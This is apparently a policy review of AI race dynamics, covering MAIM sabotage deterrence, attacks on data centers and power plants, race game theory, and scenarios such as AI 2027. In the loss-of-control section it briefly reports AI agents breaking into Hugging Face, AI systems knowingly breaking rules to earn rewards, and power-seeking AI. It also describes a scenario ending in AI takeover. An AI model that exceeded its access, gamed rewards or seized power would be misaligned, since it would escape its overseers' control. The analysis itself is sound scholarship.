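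In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives his probability for each. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He assumes the United States leads, but notes that the logic would be the same if China did.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | 70% |
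| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are guesses, but they illustrate that MAIM can fail at several steps even if each one is more likely than not. The second step alone would matter a great deal, because a six-month delay would eliminate a lead of the size the United States usually has.

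One objection is that a rival may not know when to act. The leader could gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices if progress is very fast, or never get far enough ahead to be a threat if it is slow. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would give China time, partly because he expects its spies to see inside American companies. But METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's acceleration suggests that a government relying on spies could easily strike too early or too late.

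The leader also crosses no obvious line, because a company can automate its research and add chips gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get a plane shot down, but the risk makes it more careful. A state could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show how serious it was and leave time to negotiate.

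Escalation is the most serious problem. A missile strike on American or Chinese soil would be an attack on a nuclear power, and AI data centers also serve ordinary businesses and the armed forces. Covert sabotage seems safer, but Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state can't credibly threaten to punish attacks if it can't tell who carried them out. He also stresses that beliefs matter as much as facts. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it.

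*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of MAIM by arguing that the danger comes from building superintelligence, which gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts the paper's proposals. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the conflict, but it does not show that the result would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a "Threat of Sabotage" among the ways the world could manage advanced AI, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be.

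### Power plants and data centers as targets

A state's lead in AI is easier to see because of the electricity it requires. A gigawatt data center needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. It also needs cooling equipment and either high-voltage lines or its own power plant, all of which satellites can photograph.

Photographs of a data center do not show what its chips are doing. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks outside signals alone are unlikely to show whether a site is used for civilian or military purposes. A rival might therefore panic about a data center used mostly to answer customers' questions, and miss an intelligence explosion happening on chips that have been running for years.

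A lead in AI is also easier to attack because it depends on power equipment, which cannot be moved or hidden. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include nearby power plants among the possible targets of sabotage. Delaney lists cyberattacks, covert damage to grid connections, missile strikes and, at the extreme, high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the country.

The damage would depend on which input was scarce. American companies wait years for large transformers, so losing a grid connection could stop a site for much longer than the current American lead over China. The owner might recover faster by taking equipment from another project or installing gas turbines. China has spare electricity and partly empty data centers, so it could move its chips to another site. Losing the chips would hurt China far more, because it has trouble making or importing replacements.

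A single successful attack would probably not stop a whole country's AI development. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's site in Abilene had less than 2% of the power that all American AI chips may have needed a few months earlier. To set the United States back by six months, an attacker would probably have to hit many sites, or the few that one leading company used for its research. A large campaign would be hard to keep secret and more likely than a single attack to start a war.

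Where a government builds data centers depends on whether it wants to make sabotage easier or harder. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the MAIM proposal, recommends putting them far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside, so that attacks would kill fewer people and false alarms would be less likely. Delaney adds that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the strongest cybersecurity, because weak defenses allow a rival to use hackers instead of missiles. A government that wanted to race would instead harden its data centers, put some underground and train models across many sites. But underground chips still need power and cooling, so a very large site would be hard to hide.

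### War, defeat and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state that races for dominance risks losing to its rival, starting a war, or losing control of the AI it builds.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and they see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They see little sign that China is racing now, though it might start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. They criticize Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could win without China attacking, and could then intimidate China's government or overthrow it with acceptable consequences.

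They give reasons for and against expecting war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win. Taiwan is the most obvious place for a crisis.

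Loss of control differs from the other two because it also harms the winner of the race. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and write that companies already see AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but nobody knows how likely such systems are to take over.

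Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how these risks change the case for racing. Supporters of a race see payoffs like these, where a higher number is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

Before the risks of war and loss of control are counted, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. If those risks take 1.5 points off each payoff for racing, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither country gains by racing while the other holds back. But if the rival is certain to race, racing is still slightly better than holding back, by 0.5 to 0. The argument for restraint therefore depends on each government being able to check what the other is doing.

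### Scenarios and games

Scenarios and war games can show how such choices interact, and sometimes reveal a consequence that nobody planned for. But because the designers decide beforehand what AI can do and how quickly, the results cannot show how likely an outcome is.

RAND's 2025 study *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* describes eight possible futures. They differ mainly in how centralized AI development is and who gains from it. Some favor the United States and its allies, some favor their rivals, and in others no state comes out ahead. The scenarios are useful for testing a policy against more than one future, but they are not necessarily equally likely.

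In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate. Researchers who had run 43 games over four years reported in 2024 that races made the simulated world less stable and that cybersecurity was critical. Players often reached international agreements that were hard to keep. The games provide evidence about how people bargain under pressure, but little evidence about whether a lead would be decisive, since the rules determine how much power AI brings.

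The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 after running about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027, and China steals an American model but stays behind. In one ending, the leading American company keeps racing and its AI systems take over the world. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, and the United States ends up ahead of China.

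Some readers thought the scenario underestimated China by placing it only three to six months behind the United States. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends this lag with an estimate of each side's compute. In 2024, the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. The scenario assumes that China gathers most of its share into one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. China stays close because the American company has only one and a half to two times as much compute.

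Those assumptions were meant to favor China, and later figures suggest they did. Epoch AI puts China's total share at about 10%, so the national project would need every AI chip in the country. Under the growth equation, a rival with half the leader's compute would also fall further behind during an explosion. China's steady position in the scenario therefore depends on stolen models and methods making up for some of its shortage of chips.

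The AI Futures Project does not think more researchers could close the gap. In one case in its model, AI makes the research workforce a thousand times larger, with each AI worker as good as the best human, but progress speeds up only 25 times because the workers share the same chips. By comparison, China's possible two- to fourfold advantage in human talent would hardly matter. This result depends on compute and labor being hard to substitute for each other, and the evidence on research spending has not settled whether they are.

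Energy plays a small part in the scenario. The AI Futures Project accepts that China has a big advantage in electricity, but expects the United States to find enough power for its chips in 2027 and 2028. A later intelligence explosion would change the result. If the United States keeps enforcing its chip controls poorly, China could be making large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s and would have the power to run them. In that case, the project expects America's lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later.
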